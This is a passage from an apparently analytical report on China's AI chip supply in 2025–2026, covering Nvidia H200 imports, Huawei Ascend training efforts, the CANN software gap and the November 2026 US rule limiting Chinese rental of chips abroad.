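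On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no sales of them in its forecast. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Washington to allow the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, and on November 16 the US government had announced its limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Huang returned on November 23. By then Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee export compliance. The halt could be a response to Chinese import limits, to pressure in the United States or to both. If it lasts, China will have passed up chips that it may not be able to buy later.

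### What companies tried to buy instead

Chinese companies have kept ordering Nvidia hardware where US rules still allow it. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s at about $11,400 each, a total of more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation chip much like the one whose orders the internet regulator had made companies cancel a year earlier.

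The companies may not have wanted, or expected to pay for, nearly that many cards. One person said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of them for the whole world in 2027, and another said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. A customer that wants 200,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for 2 million. Still, Chinese companies would hardly have placed orders on this scale if they were content with domestic chips. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia used the episode to complain about "outdated" US controls.

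Prices in the unofficial market are better evidence of what buyers will pay. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or nearly $900,000. Eight H200s at Nvidia's January price would have cost $216,000, and the rest of the server accounts for only part of the difference. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The H200 server's price had tripled in a year, even though Washington had legalized exports of the chip in the meantime. Demand for AI grew quickly over the same period and memory became more expensive, so the Chinese restrictions can't explain the whole increase. But 600,000 more H200s on the market would surely have lowered the price.

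Plans for new data centres also show widespread demand for Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings and power systems as well as chips, and some of the projects are only plans. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) lists universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments among the buyers. Some of these are the kind of buyer that the November 2025 guidance was meant to reach, so local officials may be ignoring it, or it may not apply to these buyers. One site in Gansu, in the north-west, was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived.

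The same report cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Nvidia supplied 34 per cent of AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, put Nvidia's share at 55 per cent in 2025. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but a large fall would fit the other evidence. Nvidia has said that its share is zero, but it was describing its ability to compete and sell directly in China, not how many of its chips Chinese companies obtain.

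### How a mandate is supposed to pay for itself

The usual argument for making companies buy worse products is that the purchases will make the products better. Part of the improvement comes from volume. Suppose designing an AI chip and writing its software costs $1 billion. If the maker sells 100,000 chips, it has to earn $10,000 on each to cover that cost, but if it sells a million, it has to earn only $1,000 on each. Manufacturers also waste less as they gain experience, and they can borrow more easily for a new production line when they can count on orders.

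Heavy use also exposes faults. If a software error appears once in every million hours of chip use, a test laboratory with 1,000 chips will run into it about every six weeks and may need 14 months to collect ten examples. With customers running 100,000 chips, the error appears every ten hours, and engineers have ten examples in about four days. Ascend's immature software badly needs this testing. Free Malaysia Today reports that some Chinese chips already rival Nvidia products, but that developers used to Nvidia's reliable software have been reluctant to switch.

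A company has little reason to switch to domestic chips first, because it would suffer the delays and crashes while its competitors would get the corrected software. Each company therefore prefers to wait for others to find the faults, and if they all wait, nobody finds them. A mandate avoids this problem by making many companies switch at once. A subsidy could do the same, but the government would have to pay for it openly, whereas a mandate puts much of the cost on the buyers.

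This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. When Chinese chipmakers struggle to find buyers, turning away an Nvidia chip can create a sale for Huawei or one of its smaller competitors. By late 2026 Chinese designers were selling almost everything they could make. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was using 98 per cent of its capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. When factories are full, keeping an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse, where it ages unused, leaves some Chinese company with less computing power and doesn't lead to the production of another Ascend.

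Keeping Nvidia out may still help Chinese chipmakers later. It lets them charge more, which can pay for expansion, and it gives engineers at the largest AI companies a reason to work on domestic software now. Officials could instead let H200s in during the shortage and promise to restrict them once domestic supply catches up, but chipmakers might doubt that promise, because by then Chinese companies would have built more of their systems around Nvidia's software and would lobby hard to keep it. Restricting imports during a shortage is expensive, which makes it a more convincing sign that the domestic market will still be there when a new factory opens.

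Leaving the guidance unpublished weakens that signal. In mid-January, officials told companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, then approved 400,000 of them later that month. An investor deciding whether to build a memory plant for 2029 can't learn much from an instruction that may change in two weeks. Protection also puts less pressure on chipmakers to improve quickly, though competition among Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and others reduces that danger.

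By refusing Nvidia chips, China gives up computing power it could have had, so the refusal isn't escalation in itself. It supports escalation only if the protected market leads Chinese companies to build more capacity than they otherwise would. In the short run, it may widen the gap with the United States, as Reuters pointed out when it reported the data-centre guidance.

### Independence, bargaining or rationing

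Chinese officials have not publicly explained why they turn away chips that their own companies want. Their actions are consistent with seeking independence, bargaining over American concessions, or limiting Nvidia chips to uses where domestic ones aren't good enough.

At least in the short term, officials seem to care more about building up Chinese chipmakers than about ending Chinese companies' use of American chips. The instruction to keep H200s in Hong Kong or abroad doesn't make the companies using them more independent, because a chip there is at least as exposed to American pressure as one in Shanghai. It does keep a competitor out of domestic chipmakers' home market, which is the purpose the *Financial Times* report gave for it. The timing of the government's actions is weak evidence that it wanted independence. The summons over the H20 came two weeks after the US government reopened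 sales, and the first reported pause in H200 orders came a month after Trump's announcement. Officials would probably have acted at these moments whatever their motive, since they have no need to block a chip that Washington is already blocking.

If Chinese officials were blocking Nvidia's chips mainly to bargain, they should have allowed imports when relations with the United States improved. They did so in January 2026, and Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) linked the approvals to warmer relations before a visit that Trump planned for April. Huang had also suggested that the chips were part of a wider negotiation, saying in Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025) that the two governments "have larger agendas to work out". Private guidance suits bargaining because officials can reverse it without embarrassment. China also had something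 to bargain for, since its negotiators had sought looser controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

Bargaining with the US may explain when Chinese officials briefly relaxed the rules, but it doesn't explain well why the rules stayed so tight. The data-centre guidance emerged about a week after Trump met President Xi, during a pause in the trade dispute. Large imports still hadn't begun six months after the US government approved ten buyers. There is no public sign that China offered to admit the H200 in return for memory or anything else.

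Most of what happened in 2026 is consistent with rationing. Officials told companies to buy the H200 only if necessary, gave the first approvals to three of the largest AI developers and reserved the chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, said smaller companies with less urgent needs were meanwhile moving towards domestic suppliers. It also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that imports of advanced chips could ease the pressure on AI research. The reported limit of close to 200,000 H200s was generous, since that many would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates is in use for all training in China.

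Deliveries were far below that limit, however. If officials were admitting Nvidia chips wherever domestic ones fell short, they should have admitted more as the waits for domestic chips grew longer. Yet in November several large companies had only about 10,000 H200s each, and the stockpile in Hong Kong was many times larger. Officials may have judged the companies' needs less urgent than the companies did, or been slow to approve shipments. It seems more likely that they were keeping Nvidia chips scarce so that even companies allowed to buy some would have to learn to work with Chinese ones.

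## Attempts to train leading models on Ascend

Domestic chips serve Chinese companies worst in training models, and officials reserved the few H200s they let in for that purpose. Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascend, but DeepSeek's attempt, the best known by an outside laboratory, failed in 2025. DeepSeek now runs a current model on Ascend chips and reportedly plans to train its next one on them.

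### Why training is harder than running a model

When a company runs a finished model, each group of chips serves its own users, and if one server fails, the others keep running. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks. At every step, each chip processes its share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The chips have to combine these results before any can continue, so one failed chip can stop all the others.

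Operators save the model regularly so that they can restart from the last copy after a failure. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 failed about once every three hours, so if restarting and repeating lost work took half an hour each time, Meta lost about 16 per cent of its chip time.

Engineers judge a training run by its utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work:

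utilisation = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or repeat a calculation. High utilisation means that the software and network keep the chips busy, but the chips themselves can still be slow. If a 910B's peak is half that of a 910C, then at 52 per cent utilisation it does about 0.2 quadrillion useful 16-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100 does at 40 per cent.

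### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The original source is an August 2025 *Financial Times* report, which relied on unnamed people and linked the attempt to a delay in R2's release. Neither company is known to have published a technical explanation, so the problem may have been the chips, the network, the software or some combination.

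The failure is puzzling, because by May 2025 Huawei said it had trained a model of about the same size and design as R1 on Ascend. One likely reason is that Huawei could design its model for its own chips, while DeepSeek had built its training methods around Nvidia's. DeepSeek had trained R1's underlying model partly in an 8-bit number format that the Ascend chips of the time could not process directly. A later DeepSeek model, V3.1, used a version of the format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The Ascend 950 can process 8-bit formats, so a second attempt on that chip would avoid at least this obstacle.

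### How Huawei trained its own models

Huawei's Pangu team described its first large success in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The team trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, the same amount as the 910B. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so the run needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 29 per cent of the number used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

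Much of the team's work went into reducing the time that chips sat idle. The team divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, arranged like stations on an assembly line. The last station is idle until the first batch of text reaches it, and the first station is idle while the last one finishes. With p stations and n batches, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + n). Each copy of the line had 16 batches per step, so its chips would have been idle for 7/23 of the time, or 30 per cent. The team then gave each station six thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. Each batch moves to the next station six times as quickly, and the idle share falls to 7/103, or 7 per cent.

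With that change and careful balancing of the load, utilisation reached about 43 per cent. The team raised it to more than 52 per cent by writing new kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on the chip. Some kernels combined several operations to avoid trips to memory, and others exchanged data with other chips while calculating. On the same assumption about the 910B's speed, the whole run would take about 90 days at 43 per cent utilisation and about 75 days at 52 per cent.

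The team reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can do lasting damage to a run. It credits changes to how the model scales numbers between layers, and those changes would help on any chip. In Huawei's own tests, the finished model was about as good as R1 at reasoning. It scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent for R1.

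Mixture-of-experts models such as R1 are harder to train efficiently because they send so much data between chips. The links between servers in the Pangu Ultra cluster carried 200 gigabits per second, about a sixteenth of what CloudMatrix provides per chip. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the same team trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Utilisation rose from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000.

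The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, processing 13.2 trillion tokens, the number the team used for Pangu Ultra, would take 105 days. The same 6,000 chips would need about 167 days at the original utilisation, so better software would save about two months.

The team also designed the model to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 possible models on a 910B cluster, varying features such as the number and width of the layers, and chose one that should train and run quickly. The chosen model has fairly wide layers, because the 910B can do a lot of arithmetic relative to the speed of its memory and network. The team kept the dimensions of the model's calculations to multiples of 256, so that they divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip multiplies. The simulator predicted that a training step would take 15.5 seconds, and the actual step took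 17.2.

Both papers are Huawei's accounts of its own chips, but they contain enough engineering detail to be convincing. They show that Ascend can train a large model when Huawei's own employees do the training. An outside laboratory with a preferred model design would have to compromise on that design or accept lower utilisation.

### Which models were trained on Ascend and which only run on it

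Other developers have announced Ascend-trained models in much less detail. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, said in 2024 that it had trained TeleChat2, a language model with 115 billion parameters, on Chinese hardware. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that works closely with Huawei, says it also trained its reasoning model Spark X1 on Chinese hardware. In January 2026 Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend machines. GLM-Image is weak evidence about leading language models because it generates images and has only about 16 billion parameters, roughly one forty-fifth as many as Pangu Ultra MoE.

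Some claims about "domestic" training cover only part of the work or involve chips other than Ascend. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips for Qianfan-VL, but only to continue training an existing model.

The distinction between pre-training and post-training matters most for a case from June 2026. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then refines its behaviour with far less computation. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government said that the team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and adjusted all the model's parameters. With common methods, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 26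 terabytes in all, which would fill 200 of the chips before any text was processed. But it need not take long. Hugging Face puts the cost of the post-training that produced R1 at less than $300,000. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the achievement but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

DeepSeek's own statements about Ascend in live service are about running models, not training them. On December 1, 2026, it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. Over two hours, each user's answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had cached most of that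 text and did not have to process it again. Speed per user is also a poor measure of efficiency, which depends on how many users each chip serves at once.

| Model | What developers did on Ascend | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Tried to train it in 2025 and gave up | Press report from unnamed people |
| Pangu Ultra | Trained it fully | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Trained it fully | Huawei |
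| GLM-Image | Trained it fully | Z.AI |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | Post-trained it | Shenzhen government |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Run it in live service | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V5 | Plan to pre-train it | Press reports from unnamed people |

Several people in the industry told a Chinese financial news service that DeepSeek intended to pre-train V5 on Ascend, which it had so far used mainly to run models (东方财富网, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expected the 950 to be the main training chip. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, DeepSeek hoped to start training on the 950DT by the end of 2026, and Huawei was expected to give it most of the first 960DTs.

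EconoTimes says training an advanced model on Huawei's hardware could take more than 10,000 chips running for several weeks. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10,000 950DTs would do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ useful 8-bit operations in six weeks, only as many as Pangu Ultra needed in 2025. The 160,000 chips that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia could do 16 times as many if DeepSeek could keep them all synchronised. That cluster would be 20 times the size of the one used for Huawei's largest documented run.

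DeepSeek's return to Ascend after a failure looks like escalation of commitment, but officials were keeping Nvidia's chips scarce, so it is hard to tell how freely DeepSeek chose. The company is still trying to obtain Nvidia chips.

### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

Most AI researchers write their code in PyTorch or a similar toolkit, which relies on lower layers of software to translate each instruction into operations the chips can run. On Nvidia's chips, those layers are part of CUDA. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades improving CUDA's kernels and its tools for finding errors and exchanging data between chips, and a generation of programmers learned their trade using it.

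Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018. A researcher who tries something new on Nvidia's chips will usually find a fast kernel for it or someone who has had the same problem. On Ascend, the researcher may have to write the kernel or wait for Huawei to write it. Faults are also harder to trace, because an error may be in the researcher's code or in a part of CANN that few people have used for large-scale training.

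Part of the difficulty came from the chips. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. CUDA programmers instead write instructions for a single thread, a small stream of work, and the chip runs thousands of threads together. Epoch AI notes that the 950 also supports this method, although supporting it takes up space on a die that Huawei was trying to shrink. Huawei has in effect given up some arithmetic speed to save programmers' time.

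DeepSeek is trying to make the choice of chip matter less. It writes many of its kernels in TileLang, an open-source language where programmers describe operations on blocks of numbers and leave much of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released TileLang tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's support, along with software for calculation and communication. DeepSeek called TileLang's programming model simpler than CUDA's, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

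### Whether the cycle of improvement has started

CANN could improve as CUDA did, with demanding customers exposing its faults. Nvidia also learns from leading laboratories what to change in its next chip. Epoch AI argues that Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and that the shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to try. If DeepSeek installed its 160,000 chips and raised their utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent, it would gain as much computing power as 53,000 more chips would provide. Those extra chips would cost about $1.1 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price, if Huawei could supply them at all. Employing a few dozen programmers who write code close to the hardware would cost far less.

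There are good signs that the cycle has begun between Huawei and DeepSeek. Two people told The Information that DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*). EconoTimes, citing the same article, reports that Huawei engineers have been working at DeepSeek's offices on calculation, data transfers and training efficiency. The two companies also developed a system of 128 Ascend 950s together. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis study, Shan and Patel (2026) write that Huawei provides chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek provides demanding work to test them on. They consider the Ascend software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

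Epoch AI disagrees. It calls the cycle "still nascent", says CANN is years behind CUDA, and points out that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The code DeepSeek released in December supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Ascend, so DeepSeek isn't tied to either. Huawei said in September that it expected customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, which suggests that they weren't doing so yet.

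The two judgements may be closer than they seem. DeepSeek employs some of the best low-level programmers in China and gets help from Huawei's own staff, so software that is good enough for DeepSeek may still be too hard for an ordinary company to use. A commentator quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) said that adapting to Ascend had taken a lot of time and brought slow returns because most inference software was tuned for CUDA. DeepSeek's published code should reduce that burden for others. A second laboratory training a large model with this code, without Huawei's engineers on site, would be better evidence of a cycle.

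Most of the progress so far has been in running trained models. That work improves kernels and communication software that training also needs, but it doesn't test whether tens of thousands of Ascend chips can stay synchronized for two months.

### A cost that chip prices leave out

The engineers' time needed to use weaker chips adds to Chinese companies' costs. Suppose that moving a laboratory's training to Ascend takes 200 engineers a year, at $200,000 each, or $40 million. That would add little more than 1 per cent to the bill for a company buying 160,000 chips at $20,000 apiece, but the same work would double the bill for a company buying 2,000. Smaller companies therefore have the most to gain from waiting for DeepSeek or Huawei to do this work first.

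A failed training run may hurt a leading laboratory more through delay than through wasted chip time. If the run takes three months, it uses up 5 per cent of the chips' five-year working life, while rivals use those months to release better models. DeepSeek appears to have lost time this way with R2 and risks doing so again with V5. Some of the spending provides experience that will make later training on Ascend cheaper, but DeepSeek's competitors gained from the months it lost on R2.

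## The November 2026 limit on renting Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company could avoid most of these difficulties by renting Nvidia chips in another country. Its engineers could keep their usual software, Chinese customs had nothing to stop, and American law allowed it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that closes much of this route. It took effect three days later. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, but Tencent reportedly expected to spend less overall.

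### What the rule covers

American export controls traditionally applied to things that crossed a border, such as chips and software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore run its models in Malaysia on chips that it could not lawfully import. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), the bureau stated in May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned.

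The new rule restricts renting by limiting the supply of chips to the companies that rent them out. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies worldwide and covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Hong Kong, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The requirement also applies when an operator exports chips for a permitted use and later switches them to Chinese customers.

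"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of arithmetic speed. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. A B300 scores 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, so the limit is about 222 B300s, roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, and sites that share work over a network count as one.

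A cluster of 758 H100s is enough to run a modest service or adjust an existing model, but not to train a leading one. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need about 14 months to do as much arithmetic as Huawei's Pangu Ultra training run. To rent a million H100s without exceeding the limit, Chinese companies would need space in more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Their installed chips will keep working, but an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips can't easily take that risk. The bureau also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. So operators have some reason to drop Chinese customers before the deadline.

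The rule's exceptions include a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way and an exemption for "commercial recommender" uses, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the rule.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters.

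Data centres in the United States are the largest remaining gap, because chips that never leave the country aren't exports. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis study (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. It favoured a bill in Congress that would let the government control both.

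### A setback with some warning

Companies had only three days between the rule's announcement and its enforcement, but they had reason to expect a rule of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the main restriction before the department published it. Chinese companies were already scrambling for foreign capacity by November 12, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues, so the expected rule had already raised demand for the chips it would restrict.

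The timing was still surprising, since Trump was days away from meeting Xi in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls the rule the bureau's biggest move on technology controls since Trump returned to office.

### How much computing power was at stake

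The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the most useful projection in October. It added up chips from every source, much as Zakaria had done for ChinaTalk in April. ServerNews gives the totals in its summary of a *South China Morning Post* article, and the figures for chips inside China can be worked out from them by subtraction.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Increase |
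|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| All other sources | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

Rented chips provide 22 per cent of the total in 2026 but 43 per cent of the projected increase. The rule therefore threatens the growth of China's computing capacity more than its current level. If rentals stayed at 1.0 million, the total would reach 7.0 million in late 2027, an increase of 52 per cent instead of 91 per cent. If Chinese companies lost every rented chip, the total would still reach 6.0 million, 30 per cent more than in 2026.

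These calculations assume that all the other sources grow as projected, which looks optimistic. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. On November 23 the Commerce Department also put seven South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist, according to Rhodium Group. One of them was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

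Two other estimates put the current rented share higher than the institute did, even though the institute was campaigning for tighter limits on renting and so had a motive to make rentals look important. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that foreign data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's April figures imply 37 per cent. ChinaTalk and the institute agree on about a million rented H100-equivalents but disagree about how much other computing power China has.

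Replacing the lost growth with domestic chips, projected at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, would take about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited a much lower estimate of Huawei's output from the Institute for Progress, equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s. At that rate, counting each B300 as 3.4 H100-equivalents, Huawei would need at least three years to make up the same growth.

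Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead over China in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. On the institute's figures, the loss of all rented chips alone would widen the lead from 6 times to nearly 9 times.

Sellers and lenders began to pull back before the 90 days ended. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Even if the bureau grants licences generously, some planned capacity will probably open late or not at all.

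### Who spent more on domestic chips and who cut back

The best evidence of how Chinese companies responded is a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access. Alibaba had planned to spend even more abroad on Nvidia hardware. Both Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their Nvidia spending to domestic chips.

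| Company | Money for domestic chips | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | More for Enflame, which it backs, with Huawei still its largest domestic supplier | Overall spending likely to fall in 2027, and a future Hunyuan model may take longer |
| Alibaba | More for T-Head, its own chip unit | May lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity |
| ByteDance | More for its own chips, with continued purchases from Huawei and Cambricon | Lenders have paused the Malaysian loan |
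| Z.AI | No reported change | Behind schedule on its next flagship model |
| Moonshot AI | No reported change | Major releases could take more than a year instead of six months |

Sources also told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would probably slow, which could mean slower growth or a decline. One source expected Tencent's overall spending to fall below its 2026 level. None of the three companies had decided how much money to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

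The companies' public statements also suggest that the limit will hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call two days after the announcement, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company could lower its capacity target and spend less on construction and equipment. Companies may exaggerate the damage from a regulation they dislike, but Lau and Wu had little to gain from alarming their own investors.

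Start-ups are more exposed than Alibaba and Tencent, which own large data centres in China. Moonshot and MiniMax, both start-ups, may have to rent capacity from companies whose models compete with theirs. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, expects the large companies to do best in the competition for scarce domestic capacity. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, so delays that added six months to a release cycle could nearly double the gap.

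### Why money cannot quickly become chips

Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan is about $2.1 billion, which would buy 105,000 Ascend 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. That is a third of the number Huawei was expected to make in 2026. DeepSeek alone wants 160,000, and Alibaba's Nvidia budget is bigger than Tencent's. Tencent can pay more to move up the queue, but because SMIC's factories are almost full, any extra chips it gets would come out of another customer's supply.

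The new rule also reduced the supply of Chinese-designed chips. A contract chipmaker must presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for a data centre and needs a licence, unless the designer or packager can show otherwise in an approved way. The rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to do that. TSMC responded by suspending some of the Chinese designers' advanced orders and steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, Reuters reported in November. Those processes are several generations older than SMIC's 7-nanometre one, and it would be hard to make a competitive AI chip on them.

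This doesn't directly hurt Huawei, which already couldn't lawfully use TSMC. But designers who lose their place at TSMC have few options besides SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines. Redesigning their chips for SMIC's process takes many months and doesn't add capacity there. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all investing in chips they design or back, so the number of companies seeking wafers from SMIC may grow faster than its output.

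High prices and advance payments from buyers can help finance expansion, but a memory plant or new production line takes years to build and bring to a good yield. Most of the money moved in 2027 will probably go to higher prices and orders for delivery in 2028 or later.

### A larger domestic share of a smaller total

Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance. The budget changes support this argument insofar as they raise the share spent on domestic chips, but a company can raise that share while building much less overall.

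Suppose a company had planned to spend 30 billion yuan on Nvidia hardware and 20 billion on domestic chips. After the rule it spends 10 billion and 30 billion. Its domestic spending has risen by half, and the domestic share of its budget from 40 to 75 per cent, although the whole budget is a fifth smaller. If domestic computing power costs 3.4 times as much, the company ends up with only about half the computing power it had planned. (The budgets are invented, and higher domestic prices would make the loss worse.)

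Most of the reported shift is therefore to replace Nvidia chips the companies may lose, rather than to escalate. Nobody has reported that any of them plans to build more capacity than it had intended before November 16. Tencent will probably cut back, as contest models predict for a laggard whose costs have risen.

A shortage could explain the cut just as well as discouragement, because a company that wants just as many chips as before may be unable to get them. Long waiting lists and rising prices point to a shortage, at least in 2027. Discouragement would be the better explanation if Tencent's orders for domestic chips shrank after the waiting lists cleared.

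Alibaba's target may eventually help distinguish the two, because it extends beyond the present shortage. At the power consumption of Huawei's CloudMatrix, 20 gigawatts would run about 10 million H100-equivalents, more than the Institute for Progress projected for all Chinese companies at the end of 2027. Wu said only that Alibaba could lower the target. Doing so would suggest that the company no longer expected to find enough chips, or enough profitable uses for them, even in the long run, though it would not necessarily mean fewer chips in the next year or two.

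The Chinese government, unlike the companies, could let in the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong, which would make up for a third of the projected growth in rentals. But Rhodium Group expects Beijing to stay committed to self-reliance, even though doing without American chips is costly.

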